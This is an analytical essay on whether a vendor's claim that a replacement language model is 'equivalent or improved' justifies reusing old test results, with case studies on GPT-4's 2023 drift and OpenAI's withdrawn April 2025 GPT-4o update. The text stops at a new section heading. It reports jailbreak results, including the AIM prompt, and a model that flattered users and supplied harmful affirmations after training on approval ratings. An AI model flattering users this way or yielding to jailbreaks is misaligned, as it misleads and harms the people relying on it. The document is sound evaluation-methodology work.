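# Can a Vendor's Claim of Equivalence Justify Reusing Old Test Results for a Replacement AI Model?

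## What the vendor claims, and what a test result is evidence of

Most organisations that use large language models rent them from a vendor, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that runs the model on its own computers. From time to time, the vendor retires a model and directs customers to a replacement. By then, a careful customer will have tested the old model at length to see how often it answers correctly, whether it makes things up, and whether a hostile user can get it to do something harmful. Whether those results are still evidence about the new model depends on what the vendor has claimed about the two models and on what each test measured.

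Suppose an insurer runs its customer-service assistant on the model that OpenAI lists as gpt-5-2025-08-07. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public retirement schedule, gives December 11, 2026 as the model's shutdown date and recommends gpt-5.6-sol as its replacement. The schedule doesn't promise that the two models behave alike, and it could hardly do so, since it recommends the same replacement for a 2023 version of GPT-4, for GPT-4o and for o1. But suppose the insurer asks, and its account manager at OpenAI answers that the new model is "broadly equivalent or improved". This is an equivalence claim, meaning a vendor's statement that a replacement model behaves broadly like its predecessor or better. The insurer's risk committee would like to rely on it, because the old model passed a long series of tests and nobody wants to pay for them again.

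### The missing premise

The committee's reasoning goes like this:

1. The old model passed test T.
2. The new model is equivalent to the old one.
3. So the new model would pass T.

The conclusion follows only if the claimed equivalence covers the property T measures, because models that are alike in one respect can differ greatly in another. If the vendor compared the models on mathematics problems, and T counted how often the assistant misled a claimant about a deadline, the comparison is not evidence of how the replacement would do on T.

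*Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) compares Meta's Llama-2 models. The largest scored 92.3% at recognising paraphrases and the smallest 89.0%, close enough that an engineer might swap one for the other. But the models based their answers largely on different words in the input, and their stated confidence matched their real accuracy to different degrees. A firm that had checked the largest model's confidence scores, and let every answer above a certain score go out unreviewed, could not have relied on that check for the smallest. These are old models that differ in size, whereas the insurer faces a change of version, but in both cases similar accuracy does not show that the models are alike in other ways.

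Published equivalence claims seldom fill that gap. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model (a copy stored at lower numerical precision to make it cheaper to run) matches its original. None of the sources stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalence, and ten used only words such as "negligible". Singh calls none of the claims false, and the audit is a single-author preprint on compression, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is among vendors in general. It does show that such a claim can be impossible to check, because no result could contradict it without a stated margin.

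Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is never a direct measurement of ability, because reading it as one already assumes a theory of what being able to do the task means. Reusing an old result therefore takes two inferences, from the score to a property of the old model and from the old model to the new one, and any weakness in the original test carries over to the conclusion about the new model.

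### What was tested

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model. An alias is a name whose underlying version the vendor can change. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model behind an ID stays constant for the lifetime of that ID, but this does not cover aliases. Since the Claude 4.6 generation these IDs carry no date, so a missing date does not mean that a name is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Models overview* as of September 2025, aliases typically moved to the newest snapshot within a week of its release. A customer who tested under an alias may therefore already be using a replacement model without having received a retirement notice.

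A vendor's claim that a replacement model was trained with the same recipe does not establish that it behaves the same way. Developers train a model in two stages. Pre-training is the long first stage, on general text, and post-training then shapes how the model responds and what it refuses. The random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training such as the starting values, can also affect behaviour. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with equal scores on ordinary tests behaved differently under stress tests when little more than the seed had changed.

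Tests differ in which of these they measure. A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition of a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". A behavioural test measures what a model tends to do, such as refuse, flatter or invent facts. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the same distinction and calls these tendencies propensities.

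The two need different mathematics. In the standard model of a capability, the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply two such curves:

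P ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Success is now likely only when the tendency θ lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. One tendency the study measured is readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. An assistant that is too ready to answer invents policy terms, and one that is not ready enough turns away customers it could have helped. The study found that differences in such tendencies led to predictable differences in performance between systems of similar capability. A vendor can therefore be right that two models are equally capable even when the insurer's old behavioural results don't hold for the replacement.

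In an adversarial test, someone searches for inputs that make the model misbehave. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, contrasts testers who look for ways to break safety measures with evaluators who check that the measures are present. Adversarial testers often look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. They commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce a response judged harmful under a stated rule. Judging thousands of responses by hand is slow, so evaluators usually use a judge model, a second AI model that applies the rule and labels each response as harmful or not.

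All these results come from a system, and the model is one part of it. The insurer's assistant also has a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation), filters that screen what goes in and out, and tools such as a claims database. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the response to a prompt P as L(P; φ), where L is the target system and φ is its configuration, including the system prompt and the randomness setting. The configuration matters a good deal, as the method in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* uses system prompts alone to move a model up and down a scale of tendencies.

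This partly helps the insurer. If the old system blocked an attack because a separate filter caught a forbidden phrase, and the filter stays, that result has a fair chance of still holding with the new model. If the old model refused, the result depended on its post-training, which the vendor may have redone. The insurer can tell which case applies only if it recorded what blocked the attack. The account manager's statement is about the model, and the vendor has probably never run the insurer's configuration.

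### Equal scores, different failures

Suppose the vendor compared the two models on the property T measures, on the same 1,000 cases, and each model failed 50. Let k be the number of cases that both failed. Each model then failed 50 − k cases that the other passed, so they disagree on 2(50 − k) cases.

| Both fail (k) | Only the old model fails | Only the new model fails | Cases of disagreement |
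|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Both models score 95% in every row. If their failures were independent, k would be about 2.5 and the models would disagree on about 95 cases. The cases that only the new model fails are called negative flips. Counting them requires a regression test, which runs the same cases on both versions and compares the results case by case, because they can't be counted from the two totals alone.

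*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) described such flips in compressed models whose accuracy had barely changed. Singh has since measured them across 1,707 comparisons drawn from public records. In 145 of these, the compressed model scored exactly the same as its original, yet in half of those cases their results differed on more than 7% of the items. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, about 17% of the answers changed from right to wrong and an equal share changed from wrong to right.

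Compression at least starts from the same trained model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied actual version updates, using six pairs of successive small models with downloadable weights. In every pair, the newer version was better on average but got some questions wrong that the older one had answered correctly. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. No single warning sign predicted which answers would turn wrong, and many of the signs tested require access to a model's internals, which a renting customer does not have.

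*MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips where the performance gap between the old and new model was smaller. This may be partly arithmetic, since a much better model gives fewer wrong answers that could be negative flips. Either way, a small difference in score is poor evidence that few answers changed, which weakens the phrase "broadly equivalent".

For some uses, it doesn't matter which errors a model makes. If the assistant only sorts incoming mail and every mistake does the same harm, a new model that makes 50 errors is as good as an old one that made 50 different errors. Which errors it makes matters when some are much worse than others, or when staff have learned where the old model goes wrong and work around it.

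### When someone chooses the input

An average over 1,000 cases describes how a model performs when inputs arrive without regard to where it fails. An attacker looks for failures and reuses any they find. Suppose the insurer had added a filter for each of the old model's 50 failures. If a new model had the same score but 50 different failures, those filters would cover none of them, and an attacker would need to find only one.

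Repeated attempts widen the gap between average and worst case. If a harmful request succeeds with probability p on one try, it succeeds at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose two models are tested on 100 harmful requests, and each has an average success rate of 1% per attempt. Model A always complies with one request and never with the other 99, while model B complies with each request 1% of the time. A vendor who compared single attempts would find the two equivalent, but after 50 attempts per request, an attacker can expect answers to about 39 of the requests from model B and only one from model A.

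Chouldechova and colleagues saw this pattern in an experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, using 100 harmful prompts and 49 responses per prompt at each setting. As they increased the randomness, the success rate of single attempts stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, while the share of prompts that succeeded at least once kept rising. Both measures are called attack success rate.

The judge model adds an error of its own. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

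TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. These shares can differ from one target model to the next. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues work out, a judge that is right 80% of the time on both of two systems, each with a true rate of 50%, gives measured rates of 46% and 60%. They also cite an earlier finding that judges often mistook a particular safe response of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. A replacement model that words its refusals differently could look safer or more dangerous for that reason alone.

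The judges are also inaccurate to begin with. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested three general chat models as judges on responses that people had already labelled, and found that they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. The human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges perform at about chance under the conditions typical of adversarial tests. An old attack success rate and a new one are hard to compare unless the same judge scored both and someone checked that judge's accuracy on each model's responses.

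Some failures are also too rare for any ordinary test to catch. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a kind of prompt that would probably not appear in a test set of a million but would appear about a hundred times in ten billion deployment prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly address this problem by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolating to larger numbers of queries. In their tests, this worked for up to a thousand times more queries. But the likelihoods come from the model under test, so someone has to measure them again for a replacement model.

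A clean adversarial result shows only that particular testers, using particular methods, did not find a successful attack in the time they had. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety reasoning, and notes that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release. Attacks that did work on the old model remain more useful than a clean result, because they are the obvious ones to try on the new model.

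### Why "improved" is the weaker word

A vendor who calls a model improved is admitting that it changed. The change can be harmless for a capability test. If the old model met a required 90% on reading claim forms and the new one is better at that task, the new one will meet the requirement too. The new model may still fail cases that the old one got right, which are called negative flips. If the old model failed 50 cases and the new one fails 30, there could be up to 30 negative flips.

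For other properties, the word "improved" can count against reuse. Some test results are reassuring because the model did badly, such as a result showing that it could not help with a cyberattack, and a more capable successor might do better. Some tendencies, such as refusing requests, do harm when there is either too much or too little of them, so "improved" could mean a change in either direction. A vendor may have reduced needless refusals, which pleased most customers but moved the model past the limit set by the insurer's compliance staff. If the vendor claimed only equivalence, and the claim was true of the property tested, the insurer could expect the old result to hold. "Equivalent or improved" doesn't specify which applies to a given property, so the insurer can rely only on what would follow in both cases.

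### The case for reuse

Even so, a rule that every change of model voids every result would be impractical. The Frontier Model Forum says that full replication takes substantial time and computing power, that manual adversarial testing is slow, and that few people have both the testing skills and the subject knowledge. Models are also replaced often. OpenAI announced retirements of language models in April, May and June 2026. It normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but notice for previews can be as short as two weeks. A customer that repeated every test for each replacement might finish only shortly before the next retirement notice.

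The vendor also knows things that customers cannot find out, such as whether it redid pre-training or only post-training, which data changed, and which filters it added. It has usually run many tests, and publishes some of the results in a system card, the document on a model's performance and safety that accompanies a release. If a vendor says it changed one component and shows before-and-after results for the properties that component could affect, that is real evidence, in some respects better than a customer could produce.

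These are good reasons to choose carefully which tests to repeat. But the cost of a test doesn't affect whether the new model would pass it, and the vendor's inside knowledge helps the insurer only as far as the vendor shares it. The phrase "broadly equivalent or improved" contains almost none of that knowledge. OpenAI says its notice periods give customers time to evaluate the recommended replacement and test how their applications behave.

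## GPT-4 between March and June 2023: behaviour changed under one name

GPT-4 is an early and well-documented case of a model being replaced by an "improved" version. OpenAI shut down the March 2023 version on March 26, 2026, and scheduled the June 2023 version to follow on October 23. The figures below therefore don't measure how current models perform, but they show what can happen to test results when a vendor updates a model.

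On June 13, 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* introduced gpt-4-0613 as "an updated and improved model". OpenAI called "gpt-4" a stable model name, but software that used that name would switch to the new model automatically on June 27. Customers who wanted to stay on the March version had to specify gpt-4-0314 instead.

### What the update changed

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. They sent both versions the same prompts on eight tasks, with the randomness setting close to zero. These are some of the results from the paper's latest version:

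| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Code that works exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code that works once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Sensitive questions answered under a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

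In the first test, GPT-4 was told to think step by step and then say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. The March version wrote out its steps, averaging 638 characters. The June version gave only an answer, about four characters long, and almost always answered that the number was composite. Half the numbers were composite, so it was right about half the time. When the researchers left out the step-by-step instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its lead over the June version came from following that instruction.

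For the code test, the researchers used 50 easy programming problems and asked for the code only. The June version usually put formatting marks around its code, which display neatly in a chat window but stop the program from running. With those marks removed, its code passed more often than the March version's had, so GPT-4 had become better at these problems. But a customer whose software ran the output directly would have seen it fail nine times out of ten.

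Resistance to misuse, by contrast, improved. The sensitive set held 100 questions that a model should not answer directly, and the researchers labelled the responses by hand. GPT-4 answered fewer of them in June than in March, both when asked plainly and when the researchers added AIM, a popular jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story. But its response rate also fell on harmless questions, from 97.6% to 22.1% on a public-opinion survey of 1,506 questions.

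An insurer relying on its March jailbreak results would therefore have overestimated the risk from AIM, which is safer than underestimating it. But AIM was one widely shared prompt, and OpenAI could have trained against it specifically, so GPT-4's fall from 78% to 31% is weak evidence about other jailbreaks. AIM still worked on GPT-3.5 almost every time, and the number of sensitive questions GPT-3.5 answered when asked directly rose from two to eight out of 100, which could be chance.

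On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers differed between the two versions.

### Capability or behaviour?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the paper had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. They argued that pre-training, which gives a model its capabilities, is too expensive to repeat, while vendors regularly redo the cheaper post-training. Behaviour can therefore change a lot while capabilities stay much the same.

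Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the prime-number test. The first version of the paper used 500 numbers, all prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, all four models were equally bad at the task and differed only in which answer they guessed. They also criticised the code test, which at that point did not check whether the code was correct once the added formatting was removed.

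The latest version of the paper includes 500 composite numbers and a count of how much of the code worked after clean-up. The clean-up figures support the objection because they show that GPT-4's coding had improved. The prime-number figures support it less well, because a model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on the new, balanced set, and the March version scored 84%.

The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. A model that checked a few small divisors and otherwise answered "prime" would do well on Chen's set and fail on Narayanan and Kapoor's. So the March version did some useful work that the June version did not. Neither test shows that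 the June version was unable to do it, and a different prompt might have restored it.

In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

The objection is a good answer to the claim that GPT-4 had become less able, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to reuse old results, because most of those results concern behaviour. The insurer tested whether its assistant refused certain requests, kept to a required format and followed its system prompt. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, these are the properties that a routine update is most likely to change. They also write that lost capability and changed behaviour can affect users in much the same way, and that software built on a model may break when the model's behaviour shifts.

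### One application across five models

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied model updates from the customer's side. They tested five GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, on labelling online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and treated each of the ten possible pairs of models as an update. The test data were 1,000 general web comments and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

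They wrote four prompts. One gave a short instruction before the text, and another gave the same instruction after it. A third described in detail what counts as toxic, and the last added two labelled examples to the short instruction. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons, and by more than five points in most of those. The table gives the accuracy on web comments for two of the updates.

| Prompt | gpt-3.5-turbo, March 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo, June 2023 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
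|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction first | 76.7% | 67.1% | 86.2% | 68.8% |
| Instruction last | 74.3% | 74.5% | 81.4% | 51.8% |
| Detailed instruction | 91.5% | 92.8% | 93.8% | 73.3% |
| Two examples added | 73.3% | 77.4% | 93.3% | 82.0% |

Customers using the alias gpt-3.5-turbo moved from the model in the first column to the one in the second without changing anything themselves. One prompt lost almost ten points and another gained four. The move from text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct lowered the scores of all four prompts and changed which one scored best. A team that had chosen the detailed instruction on the old model would have done better on the new one with the two-example prompt.

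Accuracy on the web comments can be misleading because only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic. A program that labelled everything non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any figure in the table. The GitHub discussions, 42.5% of which were toxic, are more informative about missed toxicity, which is the more serious error for a moderation team. Of the GitHub cases that went from right to wrong, 90% were toxic discussions, and severe ones were over-represented.

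Ma and colleagues argue that ordinary software regression testing does not fit language models. In ordinary software, a test that used to pass and now fails points to a bug, but a language model's individual answers change too often for that to hold. Across the updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong, and almost every update that raised overall accuracy still made some correct predictions wrong. Overall accuracy is too coarse a measure because it can hide a loss concentrated in one kind of case. They propose testing groups of related cases, such as toxic comments about politics, and counting a failure only when a group's score drops by more than a set amount.

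The second reason is that the prompt affects the result as much as the model does. When a test fails after an update, the new model may be worse at the task, or the old prompt may not suit it. A customer therefore has to record both the model version and the prompt version.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, sometimes even with the randomness setting at zero, so a test can fail even though the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) addresses this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to see how much they differ by chance. Chen and colleagues ran a simple check of this kind in 2023. GPT-3.5's survey answers differed between repeated runs 2.8% of the time in March and 7.0% in June, but 27% changed between the two versions, so chance accounts for only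 a small part of the change.

The toxicity study is exploratory and covers one task and one family of old models. Its percentages won't apply to the insurer's assistant, but the reasons it gives don't depend on them.

### What pinning a version settles

On July 20, 2023, OpenAI updated its announcement to acknowledge that most of its measures had improved but performance on some tasks might get worse. It gave this as the reason for letting customers pin a version by requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias. For a pinned model, it promised that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". It also postponed the retirement of the March snapshots, originally planned for that September.

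Vendors now publish more about such changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the alias gpt-realtime-mini moved to a December snapshot on January 13, 2026. It also names the October snapshot for customers who needed the previous one. The alias chat-latest follows the model used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gives dated summaries of new models and of changes to its specification of intended behaviour. Its retirement schedule lists each model as active, deprecated or shut down.

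A customer who pins a model version knows which model a test result is about, and can run the old and new versions side by side while both are available, as Chen and colleagues did. For customers who use an alias, a name the vendor can point at updated versions, behaviour can still change while the name stays the same, as it did in 2023. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such alias, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

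A service can change even when its underlying model does not. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they processed images. It kept the same names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. After a similar fix to GPT-5.4 in March, it had told them that no action was required. In February, it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing the software that runs it, and stated that the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, were unchanged. This assurance was narrower than the 2023 promise, which covered outputs. For some GPT-6 Astra requests, OpenAI also runs a separate monitor that can stop the conversation, so a test of the whole service partly measures the monitor.

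A customer's own settings can also change a model's behaviour. Many current models can reason before they answer, and customers often shorten or switch off this step to save money. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model whose training advice was three-quarters harmful behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behaviour became steadily worse as the harmful share rose. This shows that a behavioural result obtained with reasoning on may not hold for the same weights with reasoning off. Kaplan caused the change deliberately, in one small model, so the experiment doesn't show how often commercial models behave this way.

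Pinning can also preserve a weakness. A customer who stayed on gpt-4-0314 got more code that ran as delivered, but kept the weaker resistance to the AIM jailbreak. Attackers keep looking for new jailbreaks, so an old adversarial test result can go out of date before the vendor retires the snapshot, even though the model hasn't changed.

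## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: an announced improvement that was withdrawn

In 2023, outside researchers had to work out for themselves how GPT-4 had changed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI then explained how the update had passed the company's own checks.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes the update as an attempt to improve the model's default personality. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT supplied them. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) says another user reported that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking a medicine.

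The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback, an explanation that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

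### How the training went wrong

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, each involving new post-training. Post-training ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. When the signals conflict, their relative weights determine which kind of answer the model learns to give.

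The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

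Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. The primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by

[0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w] − [0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w] = 0.2 − 0.6w.

Training favours the candid answer as long as w is below one third. If w starts at zero, one change that raises it by 0.2 leaves the candid answer ahead, but two such changes raise it to 0.4 and put the flattering answer ahead, even though each passed its own test. A vendor that offers separate test results for each component of an update therefore hasn't shown how the finished model behaves.

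### What each check showed

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions before users see it. These evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.

The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It also measured invented facts and deception, but mainly to track progress. OpenAI hasn't reported a separate safety result for the April update. A sycophantic model could pass tests built around malicious users, because a person who wants praise for a bad plan isn't asking for anything forbidden.

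OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length. These testers knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and relied partly on judgement and taste. Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. They weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy.

The last check was an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new model and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users with the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI had also trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned to win approval. The model could score well even if its advice had become worse.

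Later research suggests that this is a general problem with user ratings. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports on a Stanford study in *Science* that tested 11 models. When people described personal dilemmas, the models sided with them 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right.

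The update had good test results, but some expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. Staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A customer can't assume that a vendor tests for a behaviour just because its published rules discourage it.

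### Why an old result would have misled a customer

Suppose the insurer's staff used ChatGPT to review disputed claims. In March, the insurer had tested how often the model agreed with a claims handler's mistaken reading of a policy, and the results were acceptable. The April update then reached its staff under the same model name. OpenAI did not actively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and the release notes gave too little detail.

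If the firm had asked whether the new version was an improvement, OpenAI could have sincerely answered yes, because its offline evaluations looked good and users seemed to prefer the model. But none of those checks covered the behaviour the firm had tested, and the March result would have overstated the new version's willingness to correct mistakes. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version, so the size of the error is unknown.

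The rollback didn't fully restore what the firm had tested. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in service. It adds that system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does, so the difference may have been small.

### What OpenAI promised and later measured

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good, and to tell customers about even subtle updates and their known limitations.

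Some evidence suggests that behaviour now affects release decisions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over how well it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its work to users.

When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI published these sycophancy results:

| Model | Score on fixed test (lower is better) | Sycophancy in live use, compared with GPT-4o |
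|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | baseline |
| gpt-5-main, the fast model | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model | 0.040 | not reported |

The baseline was the most recent GPT-4o, so the table doesn't show how bad the withdrawn update was. The figures for live use are preliminary and come from early A/B tests. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the test scored answers in much the same way, the improvement could look larger than it was.

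The GPT-5 model gpt-5-main also scored significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on avoiding threatening hate content and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers considered the failures in the second category low in severity.

Two later OpenAI system cards, the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), don't report a sycophancy score, and a third, *GPT-5.6* (2026), on that model's August update, has no section on sycophancy. All three cover mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. In the August tests, which simulated long conversations, the share of acceptable responses on emotional reliance was 98.9% for the previous ChatGPT model and 96.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI considered comparable. On self-harm, the share fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically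 significant drop, although OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses among live users.

These tests cover only part of sycophancy. An assistant that agrees with a claims handler's mistaken reading of a policy could pass all of them.

Outside researchers have also found improvement. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that a study involving City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

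### Later gaps in testing

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress and created tests of emotional reliance and mental health. It also ran these tests on the August 15 version, which had launched before they existed. The results appear in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), one of the supplements it now publishes for some updates.

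| Share of acceptable responses | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was likely to score low. The figures don't show how often it failed in ordinary use, but they reveal serious weaknesses that OpenAI's launch tests had not measured. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI said it would add both subjects to its standard safety tests.

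On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model used in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers with less flattery. According to Infobae, the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and its score on the harder questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

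OpenAI disclosed these losses in accuracy, as it had promised in 2025. But its release note gave no before-and-after results for flattery, as the AI news site Mixed pointed out, so customers had no figures to check the announced improvement. Anyone still relying on accuracy tests from early October would have overestimated the new version's accuracy.

### The case for monitoring after release

The GPT-4o episode also supports watching a model closely after release. OpenAI noticed the fault within days and had a previous version to return to. No set of tests covers every behaviour, so a customer may reasonably accept some uncertainty if it can spot problems quickly and switch back. But monitoring produces evidence about the new version only once people are using it, so it can't justify assuming beforehand that the old results still hold. Users bear the risk in the meantime, and ChatGPT had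 500 million weekly users in April 2025.

Most customers have far fewer conversations to learn from than the vendor does. Suppose an assistant gives dangerously agreeable advice in one in 10,000 conversations. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, about 50,000 of them would get such advice every week. An insurer with 200 conversations a day would have one such case every 50 days on average, and someone would still have to recognise it.

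User complaints are also a poor guide to sycophancy, because many people like being agreed with. The April update was so extreme that users shared screenshots of its answers, but a milder change might have gone unnoticed. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites anecdotes collected by Rolling Stone about ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions, and argues that the problem existed before the update and that the update made it worse. The rollback didn't solve that older problem. In August 2025, the GPT-4o version then in use still scored almost three times as high for sycophancy as gpt-5-main.

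## Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1: jailbreak resistance before and after a point release

OpenAI learned of the fault in its April 2025 update partly because users complained. Someone who finds that a new model is easier to jailbreak has less reason to report it, so a customer may learn of such a change only by testing for it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, provide a measured example. A small step in version number like this one is called a point release.

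### What Anthropic claimed for Fable 5.1

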